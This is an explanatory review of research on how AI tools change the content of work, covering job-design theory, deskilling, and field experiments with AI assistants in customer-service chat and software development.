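# How AI assistance changes the content of work: evidence from field studies

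## What the content of work is and how AI could change it

The content of work is the set of tasks a job consists of, together with the skill, freedom and judgement those tasks call for. Pay and job security are separate, so a clerk may earn more even as the work becomes duller. Since about 2020, employers have given a growing number of office, clinical and technical workers AI tools that do part of their tasks or advise them as they work. Early tools suggested replies to customer-service agents during chats. By 2026, the newest tools, coding agents, write and test whole pieces of software on a programmer's instructions. Much of the public debate about these tools is about how many jobs will survive. Psychologists and sociologists had developed ways to study how new tools change the jobs that remain decades before chatbots existed.

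### Describing a job

Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, broke a job down into five characteristics. Skill variety is the range of activities and skills the job requires. Task identity is the degree to which a worker does a recognisable piece of work from beginning to end. Task significance is the effect of the work on other people's lives or work. Autonomy is the worker's freedom to decide when and how to do the work. Feedback is the clear information workers get about their performance from doing the work itself, as when a mechanic hears the engine start.

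In what psychologists now call the job characteristics model, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know what the outcome was. Hackman and Oldham held that motivation needs all three of these feelings at once, so their overall score multiplies:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

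Because of the multiplication, a tool that reduces autonomy can lower a job's score more than one that reduces skill variety by the same amount. On the survey's seven-point scales, a job with 5 on everything scores 125. If a new system cuts skill variety from 5 to 2, the score drops to 100. If it cuts autonomy from 5 to 2, the score drops to 50. Hackman and Oldham thought that people with little desire for growth at work might find a high-scoring job uncomfortable.

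The five characteristics leave out how demanding a job is. *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979) includes this in its demand-control model, which classifies jobs by their demands (workload, time pressure, conflicting requests) and their decision latitude (the authority to make decisions and the chance to use skill). Jobs with high demands and little latitude are "high strain", and Karasek predicted that they would cause mental strain. Jobs with high demands and wide latitude are "active", and people learn in them. Jobs low in both are "passive", and he expected the general problem-solving ability of people in them to decline. Jobs with low demands and wide latitude are "low strain". In national surveys of male workers in Sweden and the United States from 1968 to 1974, the combination of high demands and low latitude was associated with strain, as he predicted.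 Demands and latitude were barely correlated (0.11 in the American data), so a tool that speeds up work could make a job more "active" or more "high strain", depending on how it affects the worker's latitude. *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010), a summary of the field, describes most of the later research as inconsistent, so it is safer to use the model to classify jobs than to predict strain.

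### Deskilling and the case against it

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) gives a bleak account of what technology does to work. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and steelworker who became a publisher, argued that employers gain by separating the conception of work from its execution. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to collect their workmen's know-how and reduce it to rules, move all planning into a separate office, and then use this knowledge to prescribe each task, its method and its exact time.

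Taylor applied this procedure to his own trade, machining. A machinist at a lathe chose the tool, the speed, the depth of cut and much else from experience. Starting in 1880, Taylor spent 26 years and at least 30,000 tests on twelve such variables, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best setting for every step. His machinists then had to follow instructions. Taylor said openly that this saved money, because men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who earned less, could now run the machines. In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster recounts critics' objections that Braverman focused on deskilling and neglected "reskilling", and that he paid too little attention to workers' own struggles.

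Economists have given the most exact form of the rival view, that machines take over the dull parts of work. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving problems and at complex communication. American data for 1960 to 1998 fitted this argument. From the 1970s, routine work shrank and nonroutine work grew at every level of education, and the shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Changes within occupations that kept the same name accounted for almost half of the resulting shift in demand towards college graduates, so job titles can be a poor guide to job content. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, cite a paper mill that the social psychologist Shoshana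 Zuboff described in 1988, where automation let production workers control more than their old single functions and take on some of their managers' work.

However, the argument depended on computers needing explicit rules. Much human skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down, so programmers could not write rules for all of it. Autor and his co-authors gave the examples of reading handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic, and wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. Language models learn from examples instead of explicit rules, and they now draft arguments and solve new problems, where humans had the advantage according to the 2003 theory.

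*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 202 American workers rated 171 tasks they knew well. The tasks more exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed ones involved personal contact and emotional awareness. A task counts as exposed if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up, which the researchers estimated from patents. The survey therefore casts doubt on the presumption that the enjoyable part of a job is safe from AI, but it cannot show that anyone has lost that part.

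"Deskilling" has two senses, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. In one, the job comes to need less skill. Neil Thompson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the university's business school, MIT Sloan, the example of taxi drivers, who once had to know the local streets and now have satellite navigation. Pay fell, and many more people could do the job. In the other sense, a worker loses a skill through disuse. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accounting software did so much that its accountants could no longer carry out one of their own procedures without it. The company discovered this when it switched to a less automated system. Either kind of deskilling can happen without the other. Driving a taxi now takes less skill, but a new driver who never learned the streets has not lost any. An accountant can also lose a skill that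 the job still requires.

### Freedom, watching, splitting and pace

Four other changes tend to arrive together, and a study of one is easily taken for a study of the rest.

Autonomy is how far workers decide for themselves what to do, how, when and in what order. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, follow earlier research in dividing it into control over timing, decisions and methods. A tool can increase one kind of control while reducing another. Nurski and Hoffmann, in *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, give the example of a head-worn device, which increases technicians' autonomy if it gives them information and leaves the decision to them, but reduces it if it prescribes the next step.

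Monitoring is the recording and scoring of workers' behaviour by people or software. Critics usually call it "surveillance". The same headset could send a supervisor a score for every repair without changing any instructions, so monitoring can increase while the formal freedom of the job stays the same.

Task fragmentation means splitting a piece of work into parts, so that a worker handles only some of them or switches among many. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Labour Organization, reviews a telemarketing experiment in which AI identified likely customers for sales agents to persuade. The stronger agents performed better, but the weaker ones could end up worse off because the cases that reached them were more often difficult.

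Work intensification means more effort, a faster pace or fewer pauses during the working day, or work that spreads beyond it. Nurski and Hoffmann cite studies of robots in which workers adapted to the machine's speed and volume. They add that work can also intensify when software takes over simple tasks, because workers lose the mental rest those tasks gave them.

### The job as a bundle of tasks

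Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask what work remains when a machine takes over some of them. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations, both once full of routine work, that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took training, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Employment of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14 to $12. The skill level of the remaining work therefore depends more on which tasks a machine takes over than on what share of the tasks it can do.

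The tasks left after automation need not stay with the same occupation, though Autor and Thompson assume they do. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect depends on how costly it is to split up the bundle of tasks that makes up a job, because labour markets price jobs rather than single tasks. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle, because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide the hard cases, and an employer cannot cheaply assign these tasks to others. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds in a theoretical model that AI can change job boundaries without automating anything, by reducing how much context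 people lose.

Augmentation means using AI to help a worker do the job better or do more of it, while keeping the worker on. Substitution means using AI to do work in place of a person, so that fewer people are needed for it. Automating a task can be part of either, so the fact that a task has been automated doesn't show whether jobs will be lost.

### A forty-hour week

In a hypothetical example, an analyst works 40 hours a week: 16 on core work (analysing and writing), 16 on routine work (formatting, filing and looking things up) and 8 on coordination with colleagues. An AI tool saves the analyst 8 hours.

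| Hours per week | Before | 8 hours move from routine to core work | 8 hours move from core work to checking AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Routine work | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Coordination | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Checking AI output | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Core share of the week | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the analyst used to finish ten reports a month and now finishes twelve. Output has risen by 20% whether the core share has risen to 60% or fallen to 20%, so no productivity figure can show which change occurred.

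Hours also don't fully describe how a job has changed, since 24 hours of core work may be both better and more tiring. Checking AI output is a form of supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated process, checks its output and steps in when it fails. In the economic model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a worker at the end of a chain of AI steps needs only enough skill to verify the final result. Crowston and Bolici, however, count evaluating and editing AI output among the skills a worker can develop. Whether the analyst with 8 core hours has a deskilled job depends on how much knowledge the checking requires.

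The saved hours may also not go to productive work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most economic models assume workers can shift effort freely between tasks, but an analyst whose reports wait on other people's data cannot. In a survey of 5,512 Korean workers that Merola and colleagues cite, part of the saved time went to leisure on the job. Alternatively, the employer may decide how to use the time. If five analysts each save 8 hours a week, they free up 40 hours, or one full-time post. With the same software, the firm can augment the analysts by keeping all five and producing more, or substitute for one by having four produce the old amount.

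### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so a later difference between the groups comes from the tool rather than from who wanted it. Such a trial shows effects on job content only if the researchers measure job content, and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, warns that laboratory trials are short, artificial and lack the teams and institutions of a real workplace. A staggered rollout, in which workers get the tool at different dates, takes place in real jobs and uses those still waiting as the comparison group. The comparison is misleading if the early group was already changing differently. In an ethnography, a researcher spends months watching and talking to people at work and can notice changes in who decides or whose tacit knowledge counts, but the method covers few workplaces and usually has no comparison group. In a survey, researchers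 can ask thousands of workers about their freedom, which no activity log records. Workers' answers deserve some trust, because in Karasek's Swedish data their ratings of the skill and variety in their jobs correlated at 0.69 and 0.64 with experts' ratings of the occupations, although he found much less research checking what people say about demands. Shirangi and Pittinsky stress that a survey taken once cannot show change. They propose that AI first reduces autonomy and may later restore it, and a single survey would cover only one of those stages.

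The effect of being offered a tool also differs from the effect of using it. Suppose a firm gives licences to 100 workers chosen by lot, only 40 ever use them, and routine work falls by an average of 2 hours a week across all 100, compared with colleagues who got no licence. If the licence changes nothing for the 60 who ignore it, the 40 users save an average of 5 hours each. A manager deciding whether to hand out licences would need the first figure, and a worker deciding whether to use one would need the second. Comparing users with non-users does not reliably give either, because people who take up a new tool may already have differed from the others. The 5-hour estimate also fails if the licences affect the 60 non-users, for instance because they now spend time reviewing what the 40 produce.

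## Field experiments in call centres and customer chat

The first large studies of generative AI in real jobs were done in customer service. The work takes place in typed chats, so employers already have a record of every message, pause and customer rating. They can also give a tool to some workers before others. In this industry, an "agent" is a worker who answers customers, and an "AI agent" is software that conducts the chat itself. Firms have used software to suggest replies to workers, handle the opening part of a task, or run whole chats under a worker's supervision.

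### Suggested replies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. The agents worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software, and most were based in the Philippines. A session lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time finding out what had gone wrong. They needed product knowledge, skill at diagnosis and patience with frustrated customers.

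The tool ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's maker trained the model further on past customer chats, labelled with how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top-performing agents. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

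The rollout took place mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users, so people on the same team got the tool at different dates. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did. However, managers chose who went first, and the agents who eventually got the tool were already resolving more issues per hour than those who never did (2.0 against 1.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent with their own earlier record, allowing for the normal gains from experience and for changes that affected everyone. These corrections reduced the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A small randomised pilot in August 2020 also suggested a gain, but the researchers had no records for its control group and used other agents without the tool as the comparison.

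The 15% rise means that agents resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, from a base of 1.97. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents also seem to have handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customers' willingness to recommend the agent hardly changed.

The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer agents. Agents in the lowest fifth for skill, which the researchers measured by past speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more issues per hour. Those in the highest fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

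### Learning or standardisation

Much of what a good support agent knows is tacit, and no manual captures all of it. Top performers, for example, ask more questions before they offer a solution and can sense when a customer needs reassurance. A model trained on their chats can learn such habits and pass them to other agents as suggestions. That would explain why the best agents gained so little, since the suggestions reflected what they already did.

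The text of the chats gives this account some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar two sets of chats were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 once they had the tool. Before the tool arrived, an individual agent's chats scored only 0.67 from one month to the next, so the convergence is substantial. Low-skill agents changed their wording the most. Customers also influence what agents write about, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

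The tool also helped most with moderately rare problems, where agents were more likely to have gaps in their knowledge. It cut the time spent on these by about 14%, compared with about 10% for payroll and account questions, which made up half of all chats. Even a novice can reset a password, but few agents have often dealt with wage deductions for child support. On the rarest problems the saving was only 11%, probably because the model's training data also contained few examples.

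These results may reflect learning. A new agent sees a good reply, tries it and watches how the customer reacts. This is more specific feedback than hearing from a manager at a weekly meeting that chats are taking too long. When the software crashed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely also still worked faster than they had before using it.

The same results can be read as standardisation. The software firm put the know-how of top agents into a model, much as Frederick Taylor put machinists' know-how into his slide rule. If an agent can perform as well after two months as agents used to after more than six, the job needs less experience than it did and so has been deskilled, even if each new agent becomes more skilled.

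Unlike Taylor's machinists, who had to obey their instructions, these agents ignored most of the AI's suggestions. But they followed more of them as the months passed, and the top performers increased their use as quickly as anyone, even though the quality of their chats was slipping. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that strong agents are less likely to write a better reply when an adequate one is ready to send. If so, the model will have fewer original solutions to learn from, since it trains on these agents' chats. The AI may also be creating new skilled work. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already had their best agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

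Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what the firm did next. If it started hiring less experienced people and paying them less, standardisation would be the better description. The researchers had no data on wages or new recruits' skills.

### Politer customers and the agents' own mood

Contact-centre agents put up with swearing and messages typed in capitals. With the tool, the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, a large change, while the tone of agents' messages, already very positive, stayed about the same. Before the tool, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that these requests fell by almost a quarter. The drop suggests that customers had more confidence in the agent. Both changes probably made the work more pleasant, but the evidence is about customers' behaviour, and the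 researchers had no survey of the agents.

Quitting could serve as an indirect measure of how agents felt, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become more cautious about it with each version of their paper. In the April 2023 abstract, they wrote that AI assistance "improves employee retention". In a November 2024 revision, they still reported that quitting fell by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 25%, among agents with less than six months' service, but added that this result deserved more caution than the others. A person leaves a job only once, so researchers can't compare the same agent's quitting before and after the tool, and managers may have given access to people they expected to stay. The abstract published in 2025 doesn't mention retention.

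Bonus targets could undo some of the benefit. Managers estimated that bonuses for measures such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and warned that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them. This could intensify work, because agents would have to handle more chats per hour to earn the same bonus.

In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied agents' mood at an American company that delivers prepared meals and answers customers by chat, email and phone. In 2021 the company introduced a tool that suggested replies, for chat only, and randomly chose the date on which each chat agent got access. At the end of every working day, agents rated their mood on a seven-point scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

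On average, mood was 0.4 points lower among agents with access to the tool. Agents who worked only in chat became happier, by about 2.1 points, while those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy, by about 1.1 points. This second group felt worse on days when they worked without the tool but better on chat days, so a survey about chat work alone would have missed the harm. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that the tool changed what these agents compared their work with, so an ordinary day on the phone felt worse than before.

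These figures should be interpreted cautiously because two points on a seven-point scale is a remarkably large effect for a tool that suggests text. The company also randomised the starting dates but not the channels agents worked in, so those who worked only in chat may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

The tool made both bad days and "very happy" days rarer. In interviews, agents said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem. Zhang and Narayandas think some of this reward disappears when the work turns into clicking on suggestions. That loss would be expected under Hackman and Oldham's model, in which people need to feel responsible for an outcome to take satisfaction in it.

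### Suggestions at Alibaba

The GPT-3 study relied on a rollout that managers controlled. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully randomised trial of a similar tool at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, which employs two of the co-authors. The trial ran for four weeks in January and February 2024. In it, 2,895 agents had an assistant running on Alibaba's Qwen language models, and 3,045 did not. All the agents had less than a year's service. They dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, usually in several chats at once. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore.

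Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These figures describe the effect of being offered the tool, which agents used in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimate that agents who used the tool in a chat identified the problem 28% faster and received a rating 0.18 points higher.

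Agents using the assistant diagnosed problems faster and led more of the conversation, while customers wrote less and more often simply agreed. But customers were no less likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point to the limits on agents' authority as an explanation. Alibaba's standard procedures determine which remedies an agent may offer, and the assistant did not change them. It gave agents no new authority to approve refunds, for example, so this part of what Karasek calls their decision latitude stayed the same.

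As in the GPT-3 study, the tool helped the weakest agents most, but here the strongest agents' ratings clearly fell. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among agents in the bottom fifth for past ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. The top fifth were the best of a junior group with about four months' service on average.

The size of both effects is open to doubt. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so four weeks of ratings are a noisy measure of skill. Some agents will have been in the bottom or top fifth by luck, and their ratings would have moved back towards the average without any tool. A comparison with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove this shift, but the regression Ni and colleagues describe makes the same daily adjustment for all agents. Their estimate for the bottom fifth, 0.81, is almost the same as the raw rise in that group's ratings, from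 2.18 to 2.98. Customers of agents in the top fifth also came back slightly more often with the same problem, which is further evidence of a real decline because the researchers had not sorted agents on that measure.

Ni and colleagues trace the decline to switching between chats. With the assistant, agents in the top fifth spent about 27% more time away from a given chat, writing in others, and replied more slowly later in the chat. Their customers were also more likely to contact Taobao again within ten minutes. These agents were not handling more chats at a time than top agents without the tool. The researchers propose that the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served them well, although the estimate for time away is only just statistically significant by a lenient test. If they are right, the tool made the best agents' work more fragmented, while most of the other agents switched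 less.

Alibaba surveyed agents anonymously five months later and received 834 replies. About two-thirds of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked agents agreed that the suggestions made their work easier. 67% said they tended to follow the suggestions during busy periods, and 28% said they did so in simple cases. The survey had no comparison group. Some respondents may not have been in the trial, because it admitted only people with less than a year's service and nearly a fifth of respondents reported more than two years.

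### Dividing the call in telemarketing

Workers who use a suggestion tool still handle the whole conversation. In Jia and co-authors' telemarketing experiment, which Merola and colleagues review, AI instead did the repetitive opening part of the job, and human sales agents then took over.

In *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2024), Jia and co-authors found that agents with AI assistance answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more. The gain was much larger for skilled agents. In interviews, skilled agents described writing new sales scripts and enjoying the work more. Less skilled agents barely improved their scripts and reported negative feelings.

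At the software company and at Alibaba, by contrast, weaker agents gained most. The tools' different roles plausibly explain the difference. Suggested replies supply knowledge that weaker agents lack. When AI takes over the opening calls, it removes work that needs little skill and leaves agents with serious customers who ask difficult questions. The job then requires more skill, and the AI gives less skilled agents no help with it.

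### Supervising an AI agent

By the summer of 2024, Alibaba had an AI agent that could conduct a whole chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial at Taobao, with 647 workers. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the agent on standard requests and answered all other customers themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat without it. The data cover 680,676 chats from August 2024, including two weeks before the agent was switched on. One co-author works for Alibaba.

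Supervision was a small part of the job. Only 5.8% of all chats were standard enough for the AI agent, so each supervising worker had about two such chats a day. The AI agent completed 35% of its 11,069 chats alone, and workers finished the rest. In 44% of the chats, a monitoring algorithm handed the chat to the worker because the request was beyond the AI's abilities, and in 9% because the customer had become frustrated or doubtful. In the other 12%, the worker stepped in unprompted.

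On standard requests, chats became about 15% shorter (Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, reading a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage), but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Chats that workers handled entirely themselves were 1.8% shorter, and their ratings were 0.09 points higher. Workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, compared with an average time away of more than three and a half minutes across all chats. Supervising an AI agent therefore let workers concentrate slightly more on the customers they handled alone, whereas the assistant in the earlier trial seems to have distracted the best human agents.

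Workers put less effort into chats when the customer was already angry at the point of takeover. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over these chats, against about 10 in other takeovers. They also asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up because effort no longer seems to make a difference. However, the comparison was not randomised, and angry customers differ from calm ones in ways that may matter, such as having less patience for a long exchange.

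Pay is another possible explanation. The workers were remote gig workers who earned a fixed amount per chat. For chats outside the AI's range, a bonus for quality multiplied that amount. For standard requests, Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume, whether a person or the AI agent did the work. A worker who spent ten more minutes calming an angry customer would apparently have earned nothing extra, while taking more care over their own chats could raise the bonus. This could explain why workers gave their spare attention to their own chats and made less effort where it was least likely to succeed. The pay rule cannot by itself explain why they tried harder in technical takeovers than in angry ones, because both paid the same.

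Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier, before the customer's mood became hard to change. Compared with similar chats that a person handled from the start, ratings were 0.52 points lower after these takeovers and 0.93 points lower after takeovers for anger. The second figure probably exaggerates the harm, because it compares customers known to have become angry with others who mostly had not, and some of the angry ones would have been difficult for a human too. Even so, the comparison suggests that freedom to decide when to intervene is a valuable part of a supervisor's job.

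Wang and colleagues consider whether a firm should make supervision a separate job. Full-time supervisors might notice trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with customers the software had failed to help, which could exhaust them emotionally, and they might lose skills they no longer used. These are predictions, because the trial tested only a job that combined supervision with other work.

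### Who gets the hard cases

If AI handles the easy chats, workers spend more of their time on hard ones. Suppose a team receives 100 chats, of which 60 are easy and take 5 minutes each and 40 are hard and take 15 minutes each. Hard chats fill two-thirds of the team's 900 minutes. If AI then resolves 50 of the easy ones, the team has 650 minutes of work left, and hard chats fill 92% of it. The hard chats are no harder than before, but workers have fewer easy ones to give them a rest in between. Workers paid a fixed rate per chat would also earn less per hour, because hard chats take three times as long.

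There is less field evidence for this than the arithmetic suggests. The clearest comes from the telemarketing experiment, where hard cases pleased skilled workers and discouraged weaker ones. At Taobao, the AI agent resolved only about 2% of all chats on its own, too few to change the mix left for workers. Neither Taobao trial could measure the effect of earlier automation, because every customer already went through a simpler chatbot and both groups of workers saw only the problems it had failed to solve.

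The supervision trial shows a second way for hard cases to reach people. A customer with a routine request may become angry because the software handles it badly, and the worker then has to deal with both the anger and the request. This was rare in the trial, with 954 such chats among 302 workers, or about three each in 17 days. It would become common if a firm gave the AI a much larger share of its chats and the AI kept failing at the same rate. The figures come from a system from August 2024, and later systems may fail less often.

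A suggestion tool does not filter cases in this way, but it may help least when a customer is already upset. According to Wang and colleagues, a companion study by Zhang and Narayandas found that AI-assisted chats went poorly when the agent had to make up for an earlier service failure.

### What the researchers measured

Most of these researchers set out to study productivity or service quality, so their data cover only some parts of job content.

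| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers measured about the job | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2020–21 | Suggested replies | Performance by skill and experience, similarity of wording, customers' tone, quitting | Autonomy as agents felt it, stress, breaks |
| Zhang and Narayandas, 2021 | Suggested replies in chat only | Daily mood, with interviews about fulfilment | Skill, autonomy, pace |
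| Ni and colleagues, early 2024 | Suggested a diagnosis and a solution | Use of suggestions, switching between chats, reply and typing times | Stress, autonomy, skill over the long run |
| Jia and co-authors, published 2024 | Handled the opening part of the sales job | Creativity in answering questions, with interviews about feelings | Skill over the long run |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2024 | Ran standard chats under supervision | Effort after takeovers, switching between chats | Mood, stress, autonomy, skill over the long run |

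The evidence is weakest on autonomy. In the suggestion studies, agents were formally free to ignore the tool, and the records show how often they did. But nobody asked them whether they felt free to ignore it, or whether managers used it to score them more closely. The evidence on fragmentation is better because the Taobao logs record each switch between chats. The evidence on intensification is indirect. Chats per hour rose at the software company, but this could be because the work got easier or because agents worked harder.

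No firm randomly assigned some workers to receive suggestions and others to supervise an AI agent. The studies differ in country, pay, type of customer and generation of software, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast between them. Even the two Taobao trials, which share an employer, tested different software on different groups of workers.

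## Trials and activity records in software development

Software teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository, which logs who made each change and when. Developers usually submit changes as proposals, called pull requests. A colleague reviews the proposal and, if satisfied, approves it for merging into the product. Researchers have used these logs to study two generations of AI tools: code completion, which suggests the next lines as a developer types, and agents, which write whole changes from an instruction.

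### Code completion and a hidden threshold

In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool built on GPT-3, over the two years after its public launch in June 2022. They began with weekly records for 187,489 developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. The main results concern 50,032 "maintainers", who run the most widely used projects, write much of the code and handle requests from everyone else. Two of the five authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot and helped fund the research.

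Hoffmann and colleagues used one of GitHub's own rules to avoid comparing keen users with everyone else. The company ranked popular projects by a secret formula and gave Copilot free to maintainers on one side of a cut-off, while most others had to pay $10 a month. Outsiders knew neither the formula nor the cut-off, so maintainers could not deliberately move themselves across it. Someone ten places inside the cut-off should therefore resemble someone ten places outside it in everything except the free offer, much as if the offer had been assigned by lottery. In what economists call a regression discontinuity design, the researchers took maintainers within 100 places of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to the data on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

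In the April 2025 version of the paper, free access raised coding's share of a maintainer's recorded activity by 5.4 percentage points, or 12%. The share of project management, which includes sorting bug reports, planning and reviewing other people's contributions, fell by 10 points, or 25%. Both effects peaked in the third quarter after the launch and later settled at about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management. The shares are based on the number of actions, such as uploading code or closing a bug report, not hours.

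The shift looks too large to be explained by the difference in Copilot use. In the first year, about 16% of maintainers just inside the cutoff for the offer used Copilot, against about 10% just outside it. If the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it, the extra six in every hundred must account for the whole 10-point fall in project management. But even if each of them had gone from doing only project management to doing none, the average would have fallen by only about 6 points. This estimate is rough, because the two figures weight developers differently and the logs miss some Copilot use, such as use through company licences. Two other statistical methods also showed a move towards coding, so the direction of the shift is better supported than its size.

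### Enrichment or loss

The change seems mostly to have enriched the maintainers' work. Surveys that Hoffmann and colleagues cite had found that maintainers were overburdened with management and wanted more time to code. Maintainers with free access also worked on about 15 more projects that were new to them and tried 22% more new programming languages, an increase in what Hackman and Oldham call skill variety.

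Maintainers with free access also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, from a base of 22. They asked colleagues for fewer reviews, assigned them fewer problems and reviewed fewer of their contributions. Hoffmann and colleagues called this solo work "autonomous" in an October 2024 version of their paper and "independent" in the 2025 version. "Independent" is the better word, because people can work alone without having any more say over what they do.

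Some of the lost contact, such as answering the same question repeatedly, was probably a nuisance. But newcomers learn when maintainers review their code, so a maintainer who stops reviewing may gain an hour of coding while a newcomer loses a chance to learn. In *Beyond Productivity*, LaMontagne quotes Frank Nagle, one of the study's co-authors, as saying of the fall in collaboration that "this may have more long-term implications than we realize". The shift was larger among maintainers with less experience or standing on GitHub, who may have had the most to learn from others. How much contact maintainers lost overall is uncertain, because the researchers could see only public projects and 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

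Maintainers choose much of their own work, unlike employees, who have managers to satisfy. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on code completion inside companies and found that less experienced developers gained most (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*). The pattern was the same among customer-service agents who received suggested replies.

### Slower, then probably faster

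A well-known trial of more capable tools found instead that AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they already knew well. The developers listed their upcoming tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed AI had saved them time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. The researchers caution against concluding that AI never speeds up such developers, since it probably did for some of the 16.

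That result is now out of date. METR, which ran the trial and tests what AI models can do, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. In the raw results, published in February (METR, 2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less among the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, even though the study paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

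The reluctance suggests that working without AI had become unpleasant for many developers by the end of 2025. Several also found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. This switching is task fragmentation, but METR treated it as a measurement problem and did not record how much developers switched.

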